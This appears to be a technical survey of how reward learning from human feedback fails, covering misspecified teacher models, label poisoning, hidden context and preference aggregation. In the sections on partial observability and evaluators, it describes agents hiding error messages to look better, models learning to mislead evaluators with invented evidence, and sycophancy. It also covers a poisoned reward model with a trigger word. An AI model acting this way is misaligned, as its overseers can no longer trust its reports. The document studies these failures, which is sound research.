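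The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous teacher model, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, is robust to small errors in the observed behaviour. In the garden, picking the path 50.5% of the time implies a g of 1.01, and picking it 49.5% of the time implies 0.99, which reverses the ranking. An owner this close to indifferent loses almost nothing from the reversal, but STARC doesn't depend on the overall size of rewards, so it counts the reversal in full. Excluding very small reward functions doesn't avoid the theorem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that are almost entirely potential shaping, which cancels out.

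These results, like the theorem about the slope, rule out a guarantee, but they rely on rewards that a learner might never choose, such as 900 and −1,000 for a gate. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards could avoid some of the failures, but point out that the restricted set would still have to contain the true reward.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also begin with a worst case. For any finite set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a teacher who behaves almost exactly as the assumed model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In one example, the teacher is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval, but only if her reward function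 is of a certain kind. The interval contains the only action in the data, yet it is so narrow that it hardly affects her overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider such a teacher unlikely in practice.

Their positive result needs the teacher's and the model's probabilities to be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this condition,

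average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL(teacher's policy, assumed policy)

where both policies use the true reward. The logic is easiest to follow with unlimited data. The best fit explains the data at least as well as the true reward does, and the KL divergence limits how much better it can be. Moving away from the best fit by some distance worsens the fit by at least c / 2 times the distance squared. The true reward can therefore be no further away than the formula allows.

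We can test the formula on the owner who overlooks two steps. At the true g of 0.5, the robot's model predicts that she picks the path 27% of the time, but she picks it 73% of the time, a divergence of 0.46. For g between 0.5 and 1.5, c is at least 0.79, so the formula limits the error in g to 1.08. The actual error is 1. If she overlooked only half a step, the robot would infer a g of 0.75 and correctly cross the lawn. In this example, a better model of the owner leads to a better estimate of g. But a limit on the error in g doesn't guarantee the right decision, since an error of 1 was enough to reverse it.

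The two sets of theorems are consistent because they allow different reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that remains with unlimited feedback. Strong log-concavity also excludes this ambiguity, because it requires the logarithm of the probability to curve in every direction, and the logarithm is flat in the direction of any potential shaping that leaves every probability unchanged. The robot in the garden can adjust only g, so it cannot add 900 at the gate. Skalse and Abate object that real problems seldom have a unique best fit and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the difference in parameters, which has the same weakness as comparing rewards number by number.

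Hong and colleagues also give a formula for an upper limit on the divergence when the discount factor is wrong. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3. That is too loose to be useful, because a divergence of 0.46 was enough to reverse the robot's choice, but the limit shrinks to zero as the two factors approach each other.

Their experiments agree with the optimistic theory. In three grid worlds, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal, while a nearer stopping point was worth 1. The simulated teachers either underestimated how often their moves went astray or gave too little weight to later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was from teachers who misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to fly. In all the tests, small differences between the teacher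 and the learner's model of the teacher led to small errors in the inferred reward.

The researchers then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled landings and used it as the teacher. The error in the inferred position fell as they moved the learner's model of the teacher from near-optimal play towards this policy. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, so the failures that Skalse and Abate describe had little chance to appear. The improved model also came from the teacher's own policy, which real learners do not have.

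The more recent *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) extends the hopeful results to learning from comparisons. Its learner can't observe the state directly and estimates it with an imperfect model of the environment. The upper limit on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first comes from the finite number of comparisons and shrinks as people make more of them. The second comes from the faulty model of the environment, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons give little information about some features.

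A faulty environment model adds a new error to the state estimate at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the total error stays bounded if the environment and the observations shrink old errors fast enough. If alpha is the share of the old error that can survive each step, the total is at most 1 / (1 − alpha) times the error that one step adds. That is twice the one-step error when alpha is 0.5 and ten times when it is 0.9. If alpha is 1 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee. Like Hong and colleagues, they keep errors proportionate by restricting the problem, in this case to rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

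### Do people judge the rewards or the decisions?

A teacher model can also be wrong about what people compare. Most preference learning assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip they see, a sum known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, which is its regret. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

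regret = value of the starting state − (rewards in the clip + value of the final state)

where the value of a state is the best return obtainable from there. Suppose the robot is at the shed, 6 steps from the house by the path, and the lawn is closed. In one clip it takes two steps along the path, and in another it takes two steps the wrong way. The partial return is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second has −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. At a beta of 1, the regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time. For complete trips from the same start, with no chance involved, the two models agree.

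Partial return and regret also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret if buying the ticket was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either measure, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

If people do judge by regret, their answers contain information that answers based on partial return would lack. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the partial return of all two-step clips by 4, so it changes no predicted preference between them. But it also turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, and a robot rewarded for every step will never finish its delivery. Adding a constant is harmless only if all trips have the same number of steps. Under the regret model, the change reverses which clips people prefer, so their answers can rule it out. Knox and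 colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify the best policies, even if people make no errors.

To test which model describes people better, they taught participants a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most steps cost 1 or 2. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The table shows each model's average loss on people's answers, using the same loss that is used to train reward models. A lower loss is better.

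| Model | Loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Even chance for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical probability of about 57% for the answer people gave, and the partial-return model's loss of 0.62 to about 54%. With 181 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With between about 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

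Participants knew the rewards in dollars and practised the game first, so they could often recognise a bad move. The regret model depends on this ability, so it will describe people less well when they can't tell what the best behaviour would have been.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the partial-return model works as well as it does if people judge by regret. The learner ends up with each action's advantage, which is its value minus that of the best action in the same state. The best action always scores 0 and the others score less, so a robot that treats these scores as rewards still chooses the best actions, whatever its discount factor. The error amounts to potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential.

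This holds for exact scores, but learned scores contain errors. If the errors give any loop a positive total, a robot that doesn't discount can gain without limit by repeating the loop. It is safer for the robot to take the highest-scoring action in each state without planning ahead. The scores also depend on the old environment. With a g of 2, the path scores 0 and crossing the lawn scores −2. If the robot also gave 0 to the three steps that the building work adds, it would keep to the path, even though crossing the lawn is now better.

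Language model training already comes close to this safer course. It usually scores each reply on its own, even in the middle of a conversation, and ignores what follows. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but Knox and colleagues point out that it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

### When the labels are wrong

The errors so far come from the person, but a recorded preference can also be wrong because of a slip, a software fault or deliberate tampering. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, the robot observes

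observed share = (1 − e) × true share + e × (1 − true share)

An owner with a g of 2 picks the path 88% of the time. If one label in ten is flipped at random, the robot sees the path picked 80.5% of the time and infers a g of 1.7. The path still gets most of the labels as long as fewer than half are flipped, so the Boltzmann model tolerates random flips when only the best option matters. A robot that knows the flip rate e can recover the true share as (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

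The 80.5% result alone can't reveal e, because it fits a g of 2 with some flipped labels as well as a g of 1.7 with none. Comparing the path with a much worse option can help, such as the route through the vegetable beds, which is worth −30. A Boltzmann teacher with a beta of 1 would almost never prefer that route, so if the labels favor it 10% of the time, the likely cause is that about one label in ten is wrong. Knox and colleagues used a similar check when they removed participants who preferred hitting a sheep.

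Flips in one direction act like a bias. If a faulty button records a fifth of the owner's path choices as lawn choices, the robot infers a g of 1.4. If it records half of them as lawn choices, the robot infers 0.9 and crosses the lawn.

An attacker can do great damage with a few wrong labels if they all concern the same kind of case. Suppose 1% of comparisons contain a certain word and an attacker reverses all their labels. The dataset is still 99% correct, but every label that shows how to treat the word is wrong. The reward model that responded to "SUDO" had also learned from poisoned data. A check with lopsided comparisons would miss such tampering unless some of them contained the word.

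## What happens when teachers cannot see everything they judge?

A teacher can record her preference correctly and still mislead the learner if she missed part of what happened. Suppose a garden owner waits in the house and sees only when the tools arrive. The path takes 6 steps, but one day the tools arrive after 4 because the robot crossed the lawn, which is worth −8 to an owner with a g of 2. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it crossed the lawn and a 75% chance that it found a clear short cut worth −4. Her expected value for the trip is −5, so she tends to prefer it to the path, which is worth −6. A robot that assumes she saw the grass infers from her answers that g is 0.5, and it keeps crossing the lawn.

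People who rate language models often cannot see everything they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users can rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model used to write it.

### How beliefs enter the feedback

Lang and colleagues assume that the teacher sees observations, such as a log file, instead of the full states. From these she forms a belief, which gives a probability to each trajectory that could have happened. She then compares the expected returns under that belief:

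V(A) = sum over trajectories of P(trajectory | what she saw of A) × return of trajectory

V then takes the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.

If the teacher sees everything, V equals the return, and unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the best policy. If she doesn't, a learner that assumes she does will learn V and mistake it for the return. Optimising V then produces behaviour that looks good to her, whatever its true value.

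A teacher's limited view does no harm in one case, when she knows exactly which policy the system follows and reasons perfectly about it. Her errors about single trajectories then average out, so she judges each policy correctly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Hiding failures and paying to look good

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which a learned policy can fail, compared with the truly best policy:

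- **Deceptive inflation.** The learned policy looks better to the teacher than the best policy does, and its average overestimation error is higher.
- **Overjustification.** The learned policy has a lower true return, and its average underestimation error is lower. It gives up value to show the teacher what it is doing, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

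They prove that if the state fully determines what the teacher observes, a learned policy that falls short of the best one must show at least one of these failures, unless the best policy looks equally good to the teacher. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

In one example, an AI agent installs a driver and then tries to install a package that needs it. Installing the driver is worth 1 and installing the package is worth 10. A failed attempt at the package subtracts 5, and we can set the additional penalty for hiding the error message at 1. The teacher sees only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it tried the package, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. A teacher who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. If the agent had left the error visible, the teacher would have valued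 the log at −4, its true value. Hiding the failure therefore raises the teacher's estimate by 2 points, even though it lowers the true value by 1.

The table shows each policy's average value in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability the teacher assigns to a hidden failure when only the driver appears in the log.

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| **Package installs half the time, suspicion 0.5** | | |
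| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try the package, report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the package, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| **Package installs one time in ten, suspicion 0.9** | | |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try the package, report errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the package, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the package installs half the time, the agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. When the package rarely installs, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but a suspicious teacher would take that for a hidden failure. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail and report the result, which is called overjustification.

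Suspicion above 5/6 would prevent the deceptive inflation, because reporting errors would then look best. But when the package rarely installs, no level of suspicion leads the agent to stop. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, whereas hiding errors produces that log only if the attempt fails and a visible success if it works, so hiding errors always looks better.

### What a model of the teacher's beliefs can recover

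A robot that knows the owner's beliefs can correct for them. If it knows that she gave the lawn a probability of 25%, it can solve −4 − 0.25 × 2g = −5 and find the true g of 2. But this works only because the robot already knows that a clear short cut is worth −4. If it had to learn the value of the short cut (x) as well as that of the lawn (y), her answers would reveal only the average:

0.75x + 0.25y = −5

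The true values, −4 and −8, satisfy this equation, but so do −8 and 4. A robot that learned the second pair would take detours to cross the grass.

Lang and colleagues generalize this. A learner with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the teacher's beliefs still can't rule out a change to the returns if some reward function can produce that change and it averages to zero under every belief the teacher forms. If no such change exists, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant.

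The installation example is still ambiguous because a successful installation leaves the same log whether the agent had set errors to be shown or hidden. Suppose the teacher thinks the two settings are equally likely. Then a reward of 10 for success under either setting would explain her choices no better than a reward of 0 for success with errors shown and 20 for success with errors hidden. A learner that chose the second set of rewards would hide errors even though its model of her beliefs was right.

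The ambiguity disappears in another example, where the agent installs a program and then, optionally, a library. The log shows nothing more whether the library installs successfully or the agent skips it. But the learner can use other logs to find the value of the steps involved in skipping, then subtract it from the average to get the value of the library. The owner's answers about a 4-step trip over open gravel would help the robot in the same way, by showing that x is −4.

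Lang and colleagues tested a learner that modelled the teacher's beliefs on four simulated cases in which the standard method had failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attribute one success to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. The learner was given the teacher's exact beliefs, which nobody could supply for a real person. Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns when no ambiguity remains. When ambiguity does remain, some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the teacher's limited sight.

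### When the learner's view is limited too

Lang and colleagues assume that the trained system observes the full state, while the learner that Zolnouri and Cayci study has to infer it. For example, one user might type "fine" because they are satisfied, and another because they are giving up. A reward model given only that word must score both replies the same, but one that estimates the user's state from the whole conversation could tell them apart.

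The analysis assumes that rewards are built from known features, that there are finitely many states with known starting probabilities, and that the teacher has correct beliefs and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. It therefore allows for a faulty view of events in the learner but not in the teacher.

When the learner's model of the environment is wrong, its belief can put probability on the wrong states. The learner averages features over that belief, so the errors carry over to the features. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the feature error at each step is at most twice the share of misplaced probability. With 5% of the probability misplaced at every step, the feature difference between two 20-step trajectories could be off by as much as 2 × 0.05 × 20 × 2 = 4. The learner then fits the reward weights to explain the teacher's correct choices with incorrect features.

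In Zolnouri and Cayci's upper limit on the reward error, the part that more comparisons can't remove is roughly proportional to the square root of the belief error. Cutting the belief error to a quarter would halve that part, and the learner would then need about four times as many comparisons to reduce the sampling error to the same level.

They calculate alpha, the surviving share of old errors, as

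alpha = (1 − overlap of next states) × (4 − 3 × overlap of observations)

where each overlap is the smallest amount of probability that any two states have in common. Overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5 give an alpha of 0.5. In the garden, however, every move succeeds, so two different cells can lead to entirely different next cells. The overlap of next states is then 0 and alpha is at least 1, which means that the theorem guarantees nothing. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for environments with little randomness.

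### Answers that agree with the reader

A reader's false beliefs can also stop her from judging an answer correctly. Suppose she is 90% sure of a false claim and values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0. An answer that agrees with her looks worth 0.9, and one that corrects her looks worth 0.1. Such misjudgments are one possible cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when the belief is wrong. Another possible cause is that readers enjoy agreement.

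In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) cite studies from 2022 onwards that found more sycophancy after preference training and in larger models. They also cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Much of this evidence is observational, so they set out to explain when training on a learned reward increases sycophancy.

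Shapira and colleagues start from the best policy under the KL penalty, which weights each answer's starting probability by exp(score / c), where c is the strength of the penalty. If a model initially agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 point higher than corrections, training raises the rate of agreement to 54% with c at 1 and to 96% with c at 0.25. They note that when a model is confident in its own knowledge, training has little agreement to amplify. If the model starts by agreeing 1% of the time, the rate rises to only 2.7% with c at 1 but to 36% with c at 0.25, so confidence gives less protection when the penalty is weak.

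Sycophancy on a prompt increases exactly when the average of exp(score / c) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections, so comparing average scores can be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections score higher on average, and with c at 1 the rate of agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With c at 0.5, the few high-scoring answers raise the rate to 93%. A developer who tested only the gentler training, with c at 1, would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

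The optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, which Shapira and colleagues trace to labellers who favour agreement. In experiments with several models, datasets and ways of adding bias, they found that rewards commonly favoured agreement and that this changed the models' behaviour in every configuration. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with, and it requires a way to recognise agreement with false beliefs.

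### Does training on approval make evaluators less accurate?

If training rewards whatever people approve, a model might learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, and they did not know whether it came from the model before or after this training.

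The researchers trained the question-answering model on two rewards, one from general chat preferences and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
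|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rose after training, but the answers and programs were barely more likely to be correct. The trained question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence to support them. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators tried.

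These findings are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They describe their evidence as partial, but argue that the bugs alone cast doubt on the conclusions. They also say that the experiments reveal little about standard training on annotators' judgements, as distinct from users' feedback.

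The evaluators' errors may still fairly measure how misleading those models were. But the study can't establish whether ordinary training produces such models, or how often. The evidence for sycophancy is firmer because it doesn't depend on this experiment.

### More information, later judgements or a better model

The most direct remedy is to give teachers the information they lack. In theory, full observation removes both failures that Lang and colleagues describe, but partial checks may not be enough. Suppose an audit exposes a share q of the installation agent's hidden failures. If the teacher's suspicion stays at 0.5 and the learner scores a hidden failure by how it looks on average, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 − 1.5q, while reporting them appears to be worth 3.5. The agent therefore learns to report errors only if the audit exposes more than two thirds of hidden failures.

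Wen and colleagues provide some evidence about tools and effort, though it is subject to the same dispute. Their evaluators could write and run tests, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), but still made more errors on them. This suggests that a check is less useful once a model has learned to pass it. Extra time could still help, since the time limit was the same for both models. An automatic detector was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. When they trained models on actual correctness instead of a stand-in for approval, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

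Collecting judgements based on full information takes more resources, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few of them with many based on partial information. They also suggest letting people question the system about what they can't see, but this requires a reliable way to get true answers from it.

A teacher who waits before judging could learn from the consequences what she missed. The owner could inspect the lawn at the weekend, but by then the robot would have made many trips and she couldn't tell which ones had damaged the grass. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating hindsight, which could avoid the wait. But the simulation would have to predict the hidden consequences correctly, or it would only replace the teacher's mistaken belief with another. OpenAI's account of its 2025 problem fits the idea that immediate reactions are a poor guide, but it doesn't show whether later ones are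 better.

Modelling the teacher's beliefs requires no extra information from her, but the only direct evidence for this approach comes from Lang and colleagues' four simulated cases. To handle sycophancy, the learner would also need to know why a reader prefers agreement. If she approves a false answer because she thinks it is true, the learner can infer that she wants the truth. If she would rather hear agreement even after learning the facts, the same approval shows that she prefers agreement. The learner can't tell which is the case from her rating alone, but it might be able to if it showed her the evidence and asked again.

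## What does a single reward learned from many people represent?

Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled choices of many people. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with A or B. For 60% of people, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. If everyone reports their favourite without error, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. Yet A is worth only 0.6 on average, while B is worth 4.

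More comparisons would not change this result, and nobody made a mistake. The learned score simply measures something other than average benefit.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The learner in this example doesn't know which group each person belongs to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but that the learner doesn't receive. They describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The instructions a labeller followed, the day of the week or a passing mood can also be hidden context. (When a teacher has limited sight, the missing information is on her side instead.)

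Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule:

Borda count of a = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual average, with an answer's comparison with itself counted as 0.5. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so answers with higher actual averages must have higher scores.

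An example from the same paper shows that the Borda count can go wrong even when the majority prefers the more beneficial answer.

| Answer | Value to people | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The 10% who value Y at 1 are among the 40% who value X at 0. In every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average value. X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats Z 90% of the time, which is enough to put Y first even though it loses to X.

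The Borda count can also be written as an average of percentiles. For each person, it replaces an answer's value with that answer's rank among all the answers, so B could be worth 10 or 10,000 to the minority in the opening example without affecting the result. Ignoring how strongly people prefer an answer disadvantages the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

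Labellers can manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, just as voters can. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer the answers in the order X, Y, Z and 45% prefer them in the order Y, X, Z. If everyone ranks honestly, X comes first. If the 45% falsely rank X last, Y comes first.

### When the ranking matches average benefit

The two rankings agree if hidden context makes each answer's value vary around its average independently and with the same distribution. Differences in mood might meet this condition, but differences in income don't, because income matters far more for advice about grants than for advice about essays.

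As with a single teacher, random errors can help because people make fewer of them when their preferences are stronger. Suppose the people in the opening example err as the Boltzmann model predicts, with a beta of 1. The majority, who only slightly prefer A, pick it 73% of the time, and the minority almost never do. A wins 44% of the comparisons, so B correctly comes first. But if A is worth 3 to the majority instead of 1, they pick it 95% of the time and it wins 57% overall. A then comes first again, although its average value is 1.8, well below B's 4.

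In general, anonymous comparisons from a mixed group can't guarantee even the right order of options by average value. Suppose half the people in one population value B at 3 more than A and the other half value it at 1 less. In a second population, half value B at 1 more than A and half at 3 less. If everyone reports their preference without error, both populations split evenly between A and B, but the average favours B in the first and A in the second.

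Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the problem remains when people make Boltzmann errors. We can illustrate one of their proofs by multiplying everyone's rewards by 100 and adding 99 indifferent people for each original person. The average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the labels become coin flips. With larger numbers, the data gets as close to pure chance as we like, regardless of which answer has the highest average reward.

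### Learning a spread as well as a score

A learner can at least detect that people disagree. The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version predicts the mean and standard deviation (sd) of a bell curve:

P(A preferred to B) = Phi((mean A − mean B) / square root of (sd A² + sd B²))

Phi is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten fixed values. In both versions, the spread represents hidden context, so it needn't shrink as the data grow, unlike uncertainty from a small dataset.

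The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which labellers had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then checked how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one, on prompts designed to trick a chatbot.

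| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

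The low quantile is the value that an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. Ranking by it penalises answers whose value is in dispute. This penalty produced the improvement, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when ranked by their means. The spread also showed that the data mixed different standards. In the bell-curve version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in value on helpfulness data and 77% on harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

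Caution is the wrong response to some disagreements. In the opening example, B has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4.9, while A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. If both distributions were bell curves, the low quantiles would be −7.4 for B and −0.5 for A, so a cautious system would give everyone A. That makes sense if people disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, but not if the answer helps some people a great deal and only bores the rest.

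### What two anchors add

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons don't fully determine the means and spreads. Adding a constant to every mean doesn't change any prediction, as with Bradley-Terry scores. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number doesn't either, because it scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that people choose the first answer 76% of the time. So do means of 11 and 10 with the same standard deviations, or means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

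Fang and colleagues remove both ambiguities with two yes-or-no judgements of each answer on its own: whether its quality reaches a low threshold t1, and whether it reaches a high threshold t2. If z1 and z2 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two pass rates, then

sd = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2)

mean = t1 + sd × z1

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If it passed the lower threshold 69% of the time instead, z1 would be 0.5, so its mean would still be 1 but its standard deviation would be 2.

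Fang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with several judgements of each pair. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on one of them, MultiPref. On the benchmark RewardBench, the standard model had an accuracy of 71.7%, a bell-curve model without anchors 73.2%, and the anchored models 78.4% to 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, two of the anchored models scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the standard model's 59.3%, although Fang and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. In reinforcement learning, the anchored rewards led to stable improvement as measured by a separate reward model, while training on the unanchored bell-curve reward soon made the policy worse.

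It isn't clear that fixing the shift and scale caused these gains. Neither affects which answer has the highest mean or the highest low quantile. The anchor labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the anchored models received information about quality that the others lacked. That information might have helped even if the comparisons had fully determined the rewards. And since the labels didn't come from people, they are weak evidence of how much people disagree about an answer.

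### Training the policy directly on mixed preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, aggregates people in the same way. A policy trained by DPO implies a score for each answer:

implied score = c × log(new probability / starting probability) + a constant

where c is the strength of the KL penalty. Shirali and colleagues show that these scores rank answers by Borda count, with each answer compared against whatever alternatives the developer sampled. The result therefore depends on the choice of alternatives, even with unlimited data about every answer.

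In one example, two groups of equal size judge three answers. The first answer is worth 6 to one group and 3 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 9, and the third is worth 4 to both. The second answer has the highest average value. DPO ranks it first if the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, but ranks the first answer highest if the third answer's share rises to 4%.

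DPO can also favour answers that nobody likes much. Suppose one group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second group has the reverse preferences, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. DPO still prefers the medium summary because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons.

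To see how often sampling matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting 23% of the sampling was enough. These rewards came from an assumed model of how political groups choose, so the figures are better evidence of what could happen in realistic populations than of how often it happens in training.

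Knowing which judgements came from the same person helps separate disagreement between people from randomness in each person's choices. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons with B. If everyone picks A 60% of the time, a person who judges the pair twice, independently, will pick A both times in 36% of cases. If 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, that will happen in 60% of cases. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of judgements by the same person, estimate from it how much people's rewards differ, and use the estimate to correct DPO. The correction is only approximate, but in a simulation it moved the policy closer to the best one.

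If every group labels every comparison, a direct method can find the policy that is best on average. Suppose one group prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 10. Under the Boltzmann model with a beta of 1, the two groups are exp(9) times as likely to both choose B as to both choose A. Dividing the exponent, 9, by the number of groups gives 4.5, the average difference in reward between B and A.

This method uses only unanimous verdicts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct loss of the general form they study can reliably find the best policy only if it also discards split verdicts. If five groups were each evenly divided, only 1 comparison in 16 would be unanimous.

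They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated groups that preferred responses of different lengths. It raised agreement with the true average ranking from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. But they collected simulated labels for each pair until the groups agreed, which would be expensive with real people. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then running DPO.

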